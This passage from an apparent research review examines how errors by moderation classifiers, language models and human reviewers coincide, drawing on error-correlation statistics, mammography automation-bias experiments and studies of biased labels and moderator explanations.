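The two formulas swap roles for violating posts, because a violation stays up under the "either may remove" rule only if both layers miss it. The table combines the wrongful removals with the classifier's and the generalist's misses from the earlier example.

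| Arrangement | Error | If independent | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may remove | Violations left up | 0.91% | 3.18% |
| Either may remove | Permitted posts removed | 4.94% | 4.00% |
| Both must agree | Violations left up | 18.19% | 15.92% |
| Both must agree | Permitted posts removed | 0.06% | 1.00% |

In each arrangement, overlapping errors make the less serious problem slightly smaller than independent errors would, but they make the problem the platform was trying to solve several times larger.

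The covariance for misses is a poor guide to the covariance for wrongful removals, and vice versa, because the two are calculated from different posts. A specialist in coded slang might catch most of the violations that a classifier misses, yet wrongly remove many of the same posts that quote slurs.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's verdict

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer decides without knowing what the machine decided. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this held even in screening, where specialists could follow a procedure that had them read the X-ray alone first. They therefore proposed a second model, in which the machine goes first and the person, who may be influenced by its output, makes the final decision:

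P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(human fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula holds however the machine affects the person, because the two conditional failure rates already include any such effect.

It also shows how a better machine can lead to a worse outcome. Imagine that reviewers receive violating posts from users' reports, with the classifier's verdict displayed beside each one. An old classifier wrongly shows "no violation found" on 20% of them. Reviewers know that it is unreliable and check carefully. They miss 5% of the violations it flags and 30% of those it does not:

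0.05 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.10

The platform then installs a new classifier that is wrong on only 10%. If the reviewers stayed as careful as before, their overall miss rate would fall from 10% to 7.5%. But suppose they come to trust the new classifier and now miss 80% of the violations that it fails to flag:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.125

The new classifier makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but the final decisions are wrong more often. In this example, the new classifier stops reducing final errors once reviewers miss more than 55% of the violations it leaves unflagged.

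Strigini and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that specialists might unconsciously become less attentive as a program improved. They also gave a reason to doubt that this happens in cancer screening. Cancers are rare among the women screened, and the program seldom misses one, so specialists may see too few misses to notice that it has improved. This reasoning may not apply to moderators, who encounter violations far more often. The mammography experiments discussed below test how people are affected when the program they use flags nothing.

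A reviewer can also do much worse on the posts the machine gets wrong even if the machine has no influence on her. In the easy-and-hard example, the generalist never sees the classifier's verdict, yet she misses 33% of the posts it misses (318 of 960) and only 7% of those it catches. The whole gap comes from the hard posts. Strigini and colleagues define an index t as the difference between a person's failure rate when the machine is wrong and when it is right, and they warn that a high value may mean either that people follow the machine or merely that both find the same cases hard. An analyst with a platform's ordinary decision logs could easily mistake shared difficulty for automation bias. To separate the two, researchers need to compare decisions on the same posts with and without the machine's verdict.

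The index does help predict where a better machine would make a difference, provided people's reactions stay the same. In an illustration by Strigini and colleagues, 90% of cancer cases are easy and 10% are difficult. The program misses 7% of easy cases and 41% of difficult ones. On easy cases, the specialist fails 18% of the time when the program is wrong and 14% when it is right, so t is only 4 percentage points. On difficult cases, she fails 90% and 40% of the time, so t is 50 points.

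Overall, the specialist misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the program's failures on easy cases to a tenth of their current rate would reduce that to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cases, which are only a ninth as common, would reduce it to 17.1%. If the program never failed, the specialist would still miss 16.6%, because the specialist makes the final decision and is sometimes wrong when the program is right.

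Covariance matters in this model too, but here it is between the program's failure rate and t. If we multiplied the program's average failure rate by the average t and added the result to the 16.6%, we would predict that specialists miss about 17.5% of cancers. The true figure in the illustration is higher, at 18.9%, because the program fails most often on the cases where its failure makes the biggest difference to the specialist.

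### Correlation neglect

Even a reviewer who thinks carefully about the machine's verdict may misuse it by treating it as new evidence when it rests on something she has already considered. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect, a term from earlier research on how people combine information from several sources.

Their medical example can be adapted to moderation. Suppose that one post in a thousand breaks a rule, and that a classifier flags 70% of violating posts and 1% of permitted ones. Among a million posts, it would flag 700 of the 1,000 violations and 9,990 permitted posts, so a flagged post has only a 6.5% chance of being a violation. Suppose also that a reviewer working alone has the same flag rates. If their errors are independent, both will flag 490 violations and about 100 permitted posts, so a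 post flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being a violation.

Suppose instead that the reviewer and the classifier both react to the same slur and flag exactly the same posts. Their agreement adds no information, so the chance of a violation is still 6.5%. A reviewer who treats the classifier's flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1%, and may remove a post she would have left up on her own suspicion alone.

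Most cases lie between these extremes, and Amin and colleagues model them by treating knowledge as a collection of separate clues. Their overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In the model, the person estimates a quantity, and the loss is the average squared error of her estimate. Each source has a precision, which is higher when its information is less noisy. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's own information and a that of the AI's. Someone who wrongly treats the AI's information as independent has an average loss of:

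1 / (p + h + a) + 2λa / (p + h + a)²

The first term is the loss she would have if the two sources were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which arises partly because a redundant AI adds less and partly because she counts the shared clues twice.

When λ is below one half, the AI always improves her estimate. When λ is above one half, the AI improves it only if its precision exceeds (p + h) × (2λ − 1), and a less precise AI makes it worse. For example, if p and h are both 1 and λ is 0.7, the person working alone has a loss of 0.5. Advice from an AI with a precision of 0.4 raises her loss to 0.514, even though the AI has some information that she lacks. An AI with a precision of 1 lowers her loss to 0.489. An AI with a precision of 1.2 lowers it further, to 0.477, but that AI working alone would have a loss of 0.455.

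This result depends on double counting. In the model, a person who knew exactly how much the two sources overlapped could discount the repeated clues, and the AI's advice would never make her decisions worse. The model's conclusion that a sufficiently capable AI should eventually decide alone also depends on the assumption that people do not learn to allow for the overlap as the AI improves.

The paper is theoretical, and its one-half threshold doesn't apply directly to moderation. A reviewer decides whether to keep or remove a post, so a small change in her estimate matters only if it changes that decision. The "clues" in a post are also hard to count. The underlying mistake applies to moderation more readily, because a classifier and a reviewer who read the same caption share much of their evidence.

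A more capable AI does not necessarily have less overlap with the reviewer. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI gathers more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that the person already has stays roughly constant. A new classifier that reads captions better may therefore be more accurate, while the reviewer already knows just as large a share of what it detects. That share can fall if the AI gains access to a new pool of information, such as patterns across thousands of accounts that a reviewer looking at one post cannot see.

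## Human and machine judgements compared on the same posts

To count the posts that a classifier and a reviewer both get wrong, researchers must give both the same posts, hide each one's decision from the other, and check both decisions against a reference judgement. A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found few that did this with language models and human moderators and reported the errors post by post. Some of the evidence here therefore comes from studies of photographs and forecasts, where the measurements are better but the task is different.

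### Counting the errors that coincide

Suppose a machine and a reviewer each judge the same 1,000 posts. The machine gets 100 wrong and the reviewer gets 80 wrong, including 40 that the machine also got wrong.

| | Reviewer wrong | Reviewer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Machine right | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, the reviewer and the machine would both be wrong on about 8 posts (10% of 8% of 1,000), so the 40 joint errors are five times as many as chance would produce. The reviewer is wrong on 40% of the posts that the machine gets wrong, but on only 4.4% of those it gets right. If she had the final say on every post, she would correct 60 of the machine's 100 mistakes, compared with the 92 expected if their errors were independent.

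The correlation between the errors measures this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the covariance, here 0.040 − 0.008 = 0.032, divided by the square root of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92, which gives about 0.39.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, into a measure they call error consistency. It starts from the share of posts on which the two judges are either both right or both wrong, which is 900 of 1,000 in the example. Two independent judges with the same accuracies would match in this sense on 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 83.6% of posts. Error consistency, or κ, is the excess over that chance level as a share of the largest excess possible:

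κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

The agreement expected by chance has to be subtracted because accurate judges agree on most cases whether or not they make the same mistakes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) gives the example of two decision-makers who are each right 95% of the time and so agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they never get the same one wrong. A platform that reports 90% agreement between its classifier and its reviewers has therefore shown very little about whether one catches the other's errors.

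κ needs care too, because its range depends on the error rates. In the example it cannot rise above 0.88, its value if all 80 of the reviewer's errors fell among the machine's, or drop below −0.10, its value if none did. A κ of −0.10 looks like almost no relationship, yet here it would mean that the reviewer was right about every post the machine got wrong.

A single error rate for all posts can also falsely suggest that a human and a machine have complementary skills. Suppose a strict machine wrongly flags 20% of permitted posts and misses 2% of violations, while a lenient reviewer wrongly flags 2% and misses 20%. Within each kind of post, their errors are independent. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each is wrong 11% of the time, and both are wrong on 0.4% of posts, a third of the 1.2% expected from multiplying their overall error rates. This negative covariance arises entirely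 because one is strict and the other lenient. Calculating the overlap separately for violating and permitted posts removes it.

Language models used as moderators can err in opposite directions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for such models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign content on average and missed only 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B missed much more than it over-flagged. Two models' errors could therefore overlap with the same reviewer's errors to very different degrees, so a result for one model does not establish how AI moderators behave in general.

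Geirhos and colleagues devised their measure to compare people with image-recognition programs. Both had to name the objects in pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes and photographs with misleading textures. Errors coincided well beyond chance among people, and even more among programs. Between people and programs, κ was close to zero for the line drawings and the misleading textures. *LAION-C* (2025), a later test with other images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and machines. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that pairs of image classifiers tended to make similar judgements even when their underlying networks differed.

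If moderation worked the same way, a platform would usually gain more from having a person review a classifier's decisions than from adding a second classifier. But these experiments used objects such as chairs and dogs, whose correct names nobody disputes. Human reviewers and moderation classifiers share written rules and training labels, which could make them err on the same posts more often.

### The posts that neither layer flags

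The table of 1,000 posts includes violations that both the machine and the reviewer left up. Nobody has a list of such violations on a live platform. When a classifier chooses which posts reviewers see, hardly any of the classifier's misses appear in the decision log, so researchers who rely on the log can study wrongful flags but cannot tell how often the classifier and the reviewers would miss the same violation.

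A moderation log may omit most of the hateful content that users see. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated reviewers who worked through tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the best publicly available models and the numbers of moderators that platforms reported, the simulated reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets across six languages.

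To find violations that both the human moderators and the automated system missed, a platform has to draw unflagged posts at random and have people judge them. User reports can't replace this sample, because whatever makes a user notice a post may also raise its classifier score. The platform can sample posts with middling scores more heavily, as long as every post has a known chance of selection and the analysts weight the results to correct for this.

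A cheaper method comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. A platform could treat users' reports and a classifier as its two catches. Suppose 1,000 posts break a rule. Reports find 600 of them, the classifier finds 500, and 400 are on both lists. The classifier has found two-thirds of the reported violations, so the method assumes that it has found two-thirds of all violations:

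estimated total = 600 × 500 / 400 = 750

The two lists together contain 700 different posts, so the platform would conclude that it had missed 50. It has actually missed 300.

The estimate is too low because reports and classifier scores are not independent. The classifier found 400 of the 600 reported violations but only 100 of the 400 that nobody reported. Crude insults in plain spelling attract both complaints and high scores, while coded abuse among sympathetic users may attract neither. If reports and the classifier had tended to find different posts, the estimate would have been too high. Researchers cannot tell from the two lists alone whether an estimate is too high or too low.

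Random sampling avoids this bias, but it requires reviewing many posts because violations are rare. Suppose those 1,000 violations are among 100,000 posts, and neither detector flagged 99,000 of the posts. Only 0.3% of those unflagged posts break the rule, so a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 30 violations. Chance variation alone could put the resulting estimate of violations missed by both detectors anywhere from roughly 200 to 425.

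The people who judge the sample also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly mark just 1% of permitted posts as violations, they will add about 100 false violations to the 30 real ones, and the platform will estimate that it missed nearly 1,300 posts instead of 300. Having a second person check each marked post would remove most of the false violations, unless both people misunderstood the rule in the same way.

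### Ten comments on AOL

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares the decisions of software, professionals and users on ten real comments from the American news portal AOL. OpenWeb, whose software runs the comment sections, supplied the data. Two comments came from each of five categories of incivility: violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. For each comment, Barnoy had the automated system's initial routing and a professional moderator's final decision. In a survey, 863 registered users cast 8,588 votes on whether to leave the comments up.

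The system and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments, four to publish and two to stop. They disagreed on both hate-speech comments, one doxxing comment and one sexually explicit comment. In three of those four cases, the system had published a comment that the professional then blocked.

| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| System and professionals | 60% | 0.20 |
| Users and system | 64.7% | 0.19 |
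| Users and professionals | 54.3% | 0.09 |

In this table, κ measures agreement between decisions, not between errors. Barnoy had no reference judgement, so the six agreements could include shared mistakes. The users' votes cannot serve as a reference, because users often applied a different standard. They voted to leave up about two-thirds of the comments, and in about a third of those votes they said the comment was toxic, but not toxic enough to remove. Barnoy does not treat the professionals as a gold standard either, because their job includes managing a publisher's legal and reputational risk.

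Ten comments are too few to show even that the system and the professionals agreed more often than they would by chance. The system would have published seven of the comments, and the professionals approved five. If the professionals had chosen their five at random, the two would still have agreed on six or more of the ten comments half the time.

The two decisions also served different purposes. When the system published a comment, it sent the comment to a professional for checking at the same time. A professional who then blocked it was following the process as designed, although readers could have seen the comment in the meantime. A disagreement here is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a disagreement between two final decisions.

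The comments were not a random sample either, because OpenWeb and the research team chose them as typical examples of each category. Barnoy notes that the data also exclude comments filtered before a person could review them. We cannot tell from the figures how often OpenWeb's two layers fail together. The figures do show how much an evaluation can depend on whose judgement is used as the standard, since 523 of the 863 users agreed more often with the system than with the professionals, and 118 agreed more often with the professionals.

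### Posts that people also find hard

Many comparisons treat the human label as correct, which hides the errors that humans and models share. *Moderating Harm* (2025), for instance, tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 5,080 YouTube comments. All three flagged 12 comments that human reviewers had considered harmless, typically because of sarcasm, informal phrasing or emotional language. If the reviewers and the models all misjudged a comment, the models' answers would have counted as correct.

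Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) come closer to tabulating errors post by post in *LLM-C3MOD*. They selected 171 Korean comments that require cultural knowledge to understand. Three copies of GPT-4o judged whether each comment was offensive, using automatically written notes on Korean references. A unanimous verdict was final; otherwise, three people from Indonesia and Germany decided by majority vote. The reference judgement was the majority view of three Korean annotators who had labelled the comment earlier.

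The copies agreed on 143 comments and were wrong about 31 of them. Their mistakes were concentrated among comments the Koreans had disagreed about.

| Korean annotators | Model right | Model wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 91 | 14 | 13% |
| Split two to one | 21 | 17 | 45% |

When the annotators split on a comment and the model got it wrong, its verdict matched that of the annotator in the minority. The counts imply that a randomly chosen Korean annotator would have been wrong on about 18% of the comments the model got wrong, but only 6% of those it got right, which is an error correlation of about 0.17. The true overlap is probably higher, because the annotators' votes set the reference, so a mistake made by all three annotators and the model is counted as correct.

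The finished process made 38 mistakes. Human moderators had no chance to correct 31 of them, because the three copies of GPT-4o had agreed and only split verdicts went to people. The moderators judged 28 comments and got 21 right, or 75%. The paper contrasts this with 43% for GPT-4o, but that was the weakest copy's score. A majority vote among the copies would have been right on 17 of the 28, so the moderators improved on it by four comments.

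Replacing the three copies with models from three companies did not make unanimity a better sign of accuracy. Park and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 together. These models were right 72% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, they would have been unanimous on about 40% of the comments and right on 94% of those. Instead, they were unanimous on 78% and right on only 72% of those, no better than one model alone. These models are now old and the comments were deliberately difficult, so newer systems may well make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make the remaining mistakes independent.

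Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied a much larger set of decisions on Reddit, covering 4.3 million actions by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 communities. About one action in seven involved a comment on which moderators, human or automated, had contradicted each other. The researchers then gave six language models the community's description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments from a balanced sample of 24,000. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score no more than about 0.5.

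| Type of case | Score of the best model, Llama 70B |
|---|---|
| Only people acted, without a dispute | 0.61 |
| People reversed a bot | 0.59 |
| People disagreed with one another | 0.51 |
| A bot acted and nobody disputed it | 0.51 |

The best model did hardly better than chance on posts that human moderators disagreed about. A platform that used such a model to settle these disagreements would be relying on it where it performed worst.

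The model did nearly as well on comments where people had overruled a bot as on undisputed human decisions. Many of those bots were simple keyword filters. One removed a comment containing "already too entrenched in education" because "tren" matched a filter for transgender topics. Any reader can see that mistake, and a language model has a reasonable chance of catching it too. Having a language model check a keyword filter's decisions could therefore correct errors in a way that having it check a divided team of moderators would not.

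Alipour and colleagues treat the last recorded action as the correct one. This assumption is most doubtful where a bot acted and nobody disputed it, because a low score there may mean that the model was wrong or that nobody noticed the bot's mistake. Almost 40% of the comments in the full log were included because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so the text of those comments may not explain the actions taken on them. These weaknesses in the reference labels could explain some of the models' poor scores, even on undisputed cases.

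The same kinds of decision also appear to be difficult for people and models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that language models used more reasoning on the moderation dilemmas that took people longer to decide. This makes it more plausible that their errors overlap, but it doesn't measure the overlap, because a post can be difficult for both and still lead them to different mistakes, or to none.

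Reference judgements are least reliable on the posts where we would most expect shared errors. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had AI models that can read both images and text apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models usually assigned the same label, and when they did, they cited similar rules. But when people judged cases on which the models had disagreed, their judgements agreed only modestly with one another (κ = 0.27). Whether an error counts as shared can therefore depend on whose judgement is used as the reference.

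### Labels that pass on the annotators' mistakes

A classifier can learn the misunderstandings of the annotators who label its training data. Suppose these annotators tend to mistake a dialect for abuse. A classifier trained on their labels checks 100 permitted posts in that dialect and flags 20. The annotators would have marked 18 of those 20 as abusive, so if they also supply the test labels, 90% of the flags appear correct. All 20 flags are wrong, and a reviewer with the same misconception would uphold 18 of them.

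In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues documented such a pattern for African American English in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In widely used collections of labelled tweets, annotators had marked tweets with features of the dialect as toxic more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the association, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American.

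The difference could partly reflect what the tweets said, so it does not by itself prove that the labels were wrong. But Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that drawing annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race made them less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels therefore seem to have resulted from missing context.

Later work has found similar problems in newer systems, though human and machine judgements are not always related in the same way. On a neighbourhood social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described their own experiences of racism, and other users disproportionately flagged those posts for removal too. If a platform treated a user's report as independent confirmation of a classifier's score, it could become more confident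 about removing these posts. The two-detector estimate would also be unreliable here, because the two sets of flags are not independent.

People do better than machines on some in-group language. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared how language models treated slurs on Twitter with annotators' judgements of whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed (used by members of the targeted group about themselves). Models built for moderation showed no consistent advantage over general-purpose ones. One model assigned largely the same categories to derogatory and reclaimed uses. Annotators who recognise a reclaimed slur could correct such a model's mistakes, but the unprompted annotators in the 2019 research would have repeated many of their classifier's mistakes.

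Having people correct a model after training may also leave the less visible part of a bias in place. Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* describes research in which human feedback made language models' overt stereotypes of Black people more favourable but left covert ones largely unchanged. The research did not test moderation decisions, but it suggests why human reviewers might miss a bias that a comparison between dialects would reveal.

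The later studies do not isolate training labels as the cause. A classifier and a user might both flag a description of racism because it quotes racist words, even if neither learned from the other. Researchers could test whether the labels are responsible by training otherwise identical classifiers on labels from different groups of people and comparing how often each one misjudges the same posts as the platform's reviewers.

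### How much overlap useful advice can withstand

So far, the reviewer has not used the machine's judgement. If she does, overlapping errors limit what she can gain, even if she reasons perfectly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses someone who knows how the AI's judgements relate to her own but not exactly how closely they follow the truth.

In their basic model, a person estimates a quantity from two signals, her own and the AI's. Each signal reflects the truth plus some error. If she knew exactly how both signals related to the truth, she could improve her estimate whenever the AI's signal contained useful information she lacked. But suppose all she knows about the AI's accuracy is that its signal tends to rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount. She wants a rule that uses the AI's signal and is certain to give a more accurate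 estimate than her own judgement, for any AI that meets that minimum.

Such a rule always exists if she can be sure that the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. She works out how much of the AI's signal she could have predicted from her own, then adjusts her estimate slightly in the direction of the remainder. If the errors might be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is possible only if:

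γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest covariance between the human and AI errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in her own signal that comes from error. She can tolerate less overlap between the errors when her own judgement is better. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in her signal is error, the error covariance must be below 0.2. If only a tenth is error, the limit drops to 0.04. Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions about whether to invest in a project, which are closer in form to a decision to keep or remove a post.

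They compared people's predictions with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two collections, neither of which comes from content moderation. The first, ForecastBench, supplied 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and time-series data. The second, from a programme called TESS, contained predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Human and AI errors were positively correlated in both, at 0.963 for ForecastBench and 0.216 for the survey experiments.

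The researchers then tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions.

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict and correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason as a contrarian | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Depart from its own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Depart from people's stated reasoning | 0.985 | not tested |
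| Use restricted information | 0.967 | not tested |

Asking the model to correct human errors made the correlation on ForecastBench even higher. The contrarian prompt reduced it most, but Byun and Wilder report that only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

In that one case, the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt made the model's predictions less accurate but more useful when combined with human ones. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined predictions had an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for the best use of the human predictions alone. The improvement was small, partly because the people were already much more accurate than the model. On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt more than halved the model's own error but reduced the combined error only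 from 0.154 to 0.153.

The correlation of 0.963 is a poor guide to what a platform should expect. An unlikely event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which alone can raise the correlation, whereas a post has no later outcome that could surprise both the classifier and the reviewer. Still, as the survey result illustrates, a platform choosing a model to advise its reviewers could get less help from the more accurate of two candidates.

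## Experiments in which reviewers see the machine's verdict

Many tools show the reviewer the machine's verdict before she decides. A wrong verdict can lead her into two kinds of error, both forms of automation bias. She may accept a wrong flag and remove a permitted post, which psychologists call an error of commission, or she may miss a violation because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission.

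*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes laboratory experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which students did monitoring tasks like a pilot's. The students knew that their automated aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments never did. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. A reliable aid improved their performance, but students with an imperfect one made more errors than students with none.

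In moderation, errors of omission can occur only when something the classifier left unflagged reaches a reviewer, for instance through a user's report, or when the classifier flags one part of a post as spam but overlooks a threat in another.

### Cancers that the program did not mark

The best measurements of this effect come from breast-cancer screening. In a British trial, fifty film readers, most of them radiologists, judged 180 mammogram cases with and without a program's marks on suspicious areas. The marks made no significant difference on average, but the program missed too few cancers for the trial to measure how its misses affected the readers.

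*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the computer-aided detection (CAD) program had failed on 20 of these, marking the wrong place on 11 and making no mark on nine. The researchers kept the set similar to the earlier ones so that readers would not notice how much worse the program was doing. This seems to have worked with some readers. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of them found the marks more useful than before.

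Twenty readers who saw the films with the computer's marks recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers gave the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Case | Number | Correct decisions with the program's output | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
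| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, not marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, not marked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, which readers without the program caught more than twice as often as readers with it. Experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it.

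Readers who used the program were better at clearing healthy women whose films it had left unmarked. They seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance, which helped them clear the 18 healthy women but made them more likely to miss cancer in the nine who had it.

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results and could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. Readers with the program also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they may mean this group was more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, the missing marks caused only part of the 25-point gap.

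### Gains and losses behind an average near zero

An effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in the original trial. Each of its sets contained 15 to 25 cancers, of which only one or two had no marks. If the detection rate for those had fallen by 25 percentage points, the overall rate would have fallen by roughly one to three points.

The average may also have hidden opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. Using readings made without the program, they measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's skill as the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled. They then used a regression to estimate how the program's marks changed the chance that a reader of a given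 skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

With the program, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or roughly 32 more detections in about 1,980 readings. The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers, or roughly 13 fewer detections in about 90 readings. The trial's overall average was therefore a poor estimate of the program's effect on any particular reader.

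The program also did worst on the cancers that readers most needed help with. It correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but 27% of the difficult ones, while the six best readers, working unaided, found 40% of the difficult ones. In separate analyses of the cancers the program had marked correctly and incorrectly, the change in these six readers' performance was not significant for either group, so the results don't show that missing marks led them to abandon correct decisions.

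This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers separated the six readers from the other 44 after seeing where the effect changed direction. People selected for doing well on one test also tend to do a little worse on the next. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found (p = 0.08). That is weak evidence, given how close the p-value was to significance and that the top group had only six readers. The gain for less skilled readers and the loss for skilled ones are best treated as a hypothesis for other tools, including moderation tools.

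The trial data also show a benefit for healthy women. When readers were unsure about a healthy woman's films without the program, their decisions with it tended to be closer to the correct one.

### Why "over-reliance" explains too little

In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency is only one of several possible causes of such errors, and that a program can make people miss things even if they distrust it. Complacency, meaning that people let the machine do their work, is a common explanation, and the obvious remedy for it is to train them to be more vigilant.

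A reader may stop searching a film too early because it has no marks, which can be quite reasonable. The program marked most healthy women's films somewhere, so the absence of marks was useful evidence. In each of the original trial's sets, one or two of the roughly ten unmarked cases were cancers. In the City University experiment, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were. Readers who had learned from the trial that an unmarked film was usually safe were relying on that pattern with films chosen so that it would not hold.

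Or a reader may search thoroughly and notice a faint abnormality, but demand stronger evidence than she would have without the program. A screening service can follow up only a limited number of women, so if the program's marks lead readers to recall more women, the readers may compensate by becoming stricter about anything it has not marked. Some readers may even reverse a decision to recall a woman after seeing no mark, although their instructions forbade this.

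False marks can also do harm by taking up time and attention. The program placed about two marks on each case, and radiologists felt obliged to explain each one. A reader who has dismissed several obviously false marks on a film may also dismiss the correct one beside them, and so miss a cancer that trusting the program more would have helped her catch.

These causes call for different remedies. If readers stop searching too soon, a platform or hospital could make them record a decision before they see the machine's output. But Alberdi and colleagues warn that this might add to the time pressure that shortens the search, and it might not help readers who have raised their standard of evidence. Telling readers to be more suspicious would not reduce the time they spend on false marks.

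Dratsch, who led later research on mammography with AI, raised the same concern, telling Inside Precision Medicine that automation bias may become a problem because screening is so repetitive and standardised. Much moderation work is also repetitive and standardised.

### Explanations shown to moderators

Moderation tools can show moderators why a post was flagged. This explanation might help a moderator notice that a flag is wrong, but if it is persuasive, it might instead lead her to accept the mistake.

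In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 English posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words tagged. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

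The researchers took most of the explanations from an existing dataset because the best available model got too many wrong. They then added errors deliberately. In each batch, 80 posts broke no rule but came with an explanation of why they broke one, and another 80 broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation.

Moderators took about 18 seconds per post without explanations. The tags saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the text of the rule saved no time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors.

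This is encouraging evidence about errors of commission, but it rests mainly on the 80 permitted posts, because a moderator who blindly followed the explanations would have wrongly removed all of those but still made the right decision on the 80 hateful posts with wrong explanations. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, since the researchers never presented a violating post as harmless.

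The moderators may have resisted the bad explanations because they knew the rules well and had instructions to judge the post, not the explanation. Many also paid little attention to the rule text. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. In the same survey, 60% said they used the tags consistently.

People without that training were easier to sway in an experiment by Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), described in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. The researchers recruited 2,400 American online crowd workers to rate 100 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. For each tweet, GPT-3 wrote one explanation arguing that the tweet was hateful and another arguing that it was not. The researchers report that these explanations could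 lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets.

The crowd workers also rated how persuasive the explanations were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Tweet's original label | GPT-3's case that it was hateful | GPT-3's case that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Not hateful | 3.37 | 3.03 |

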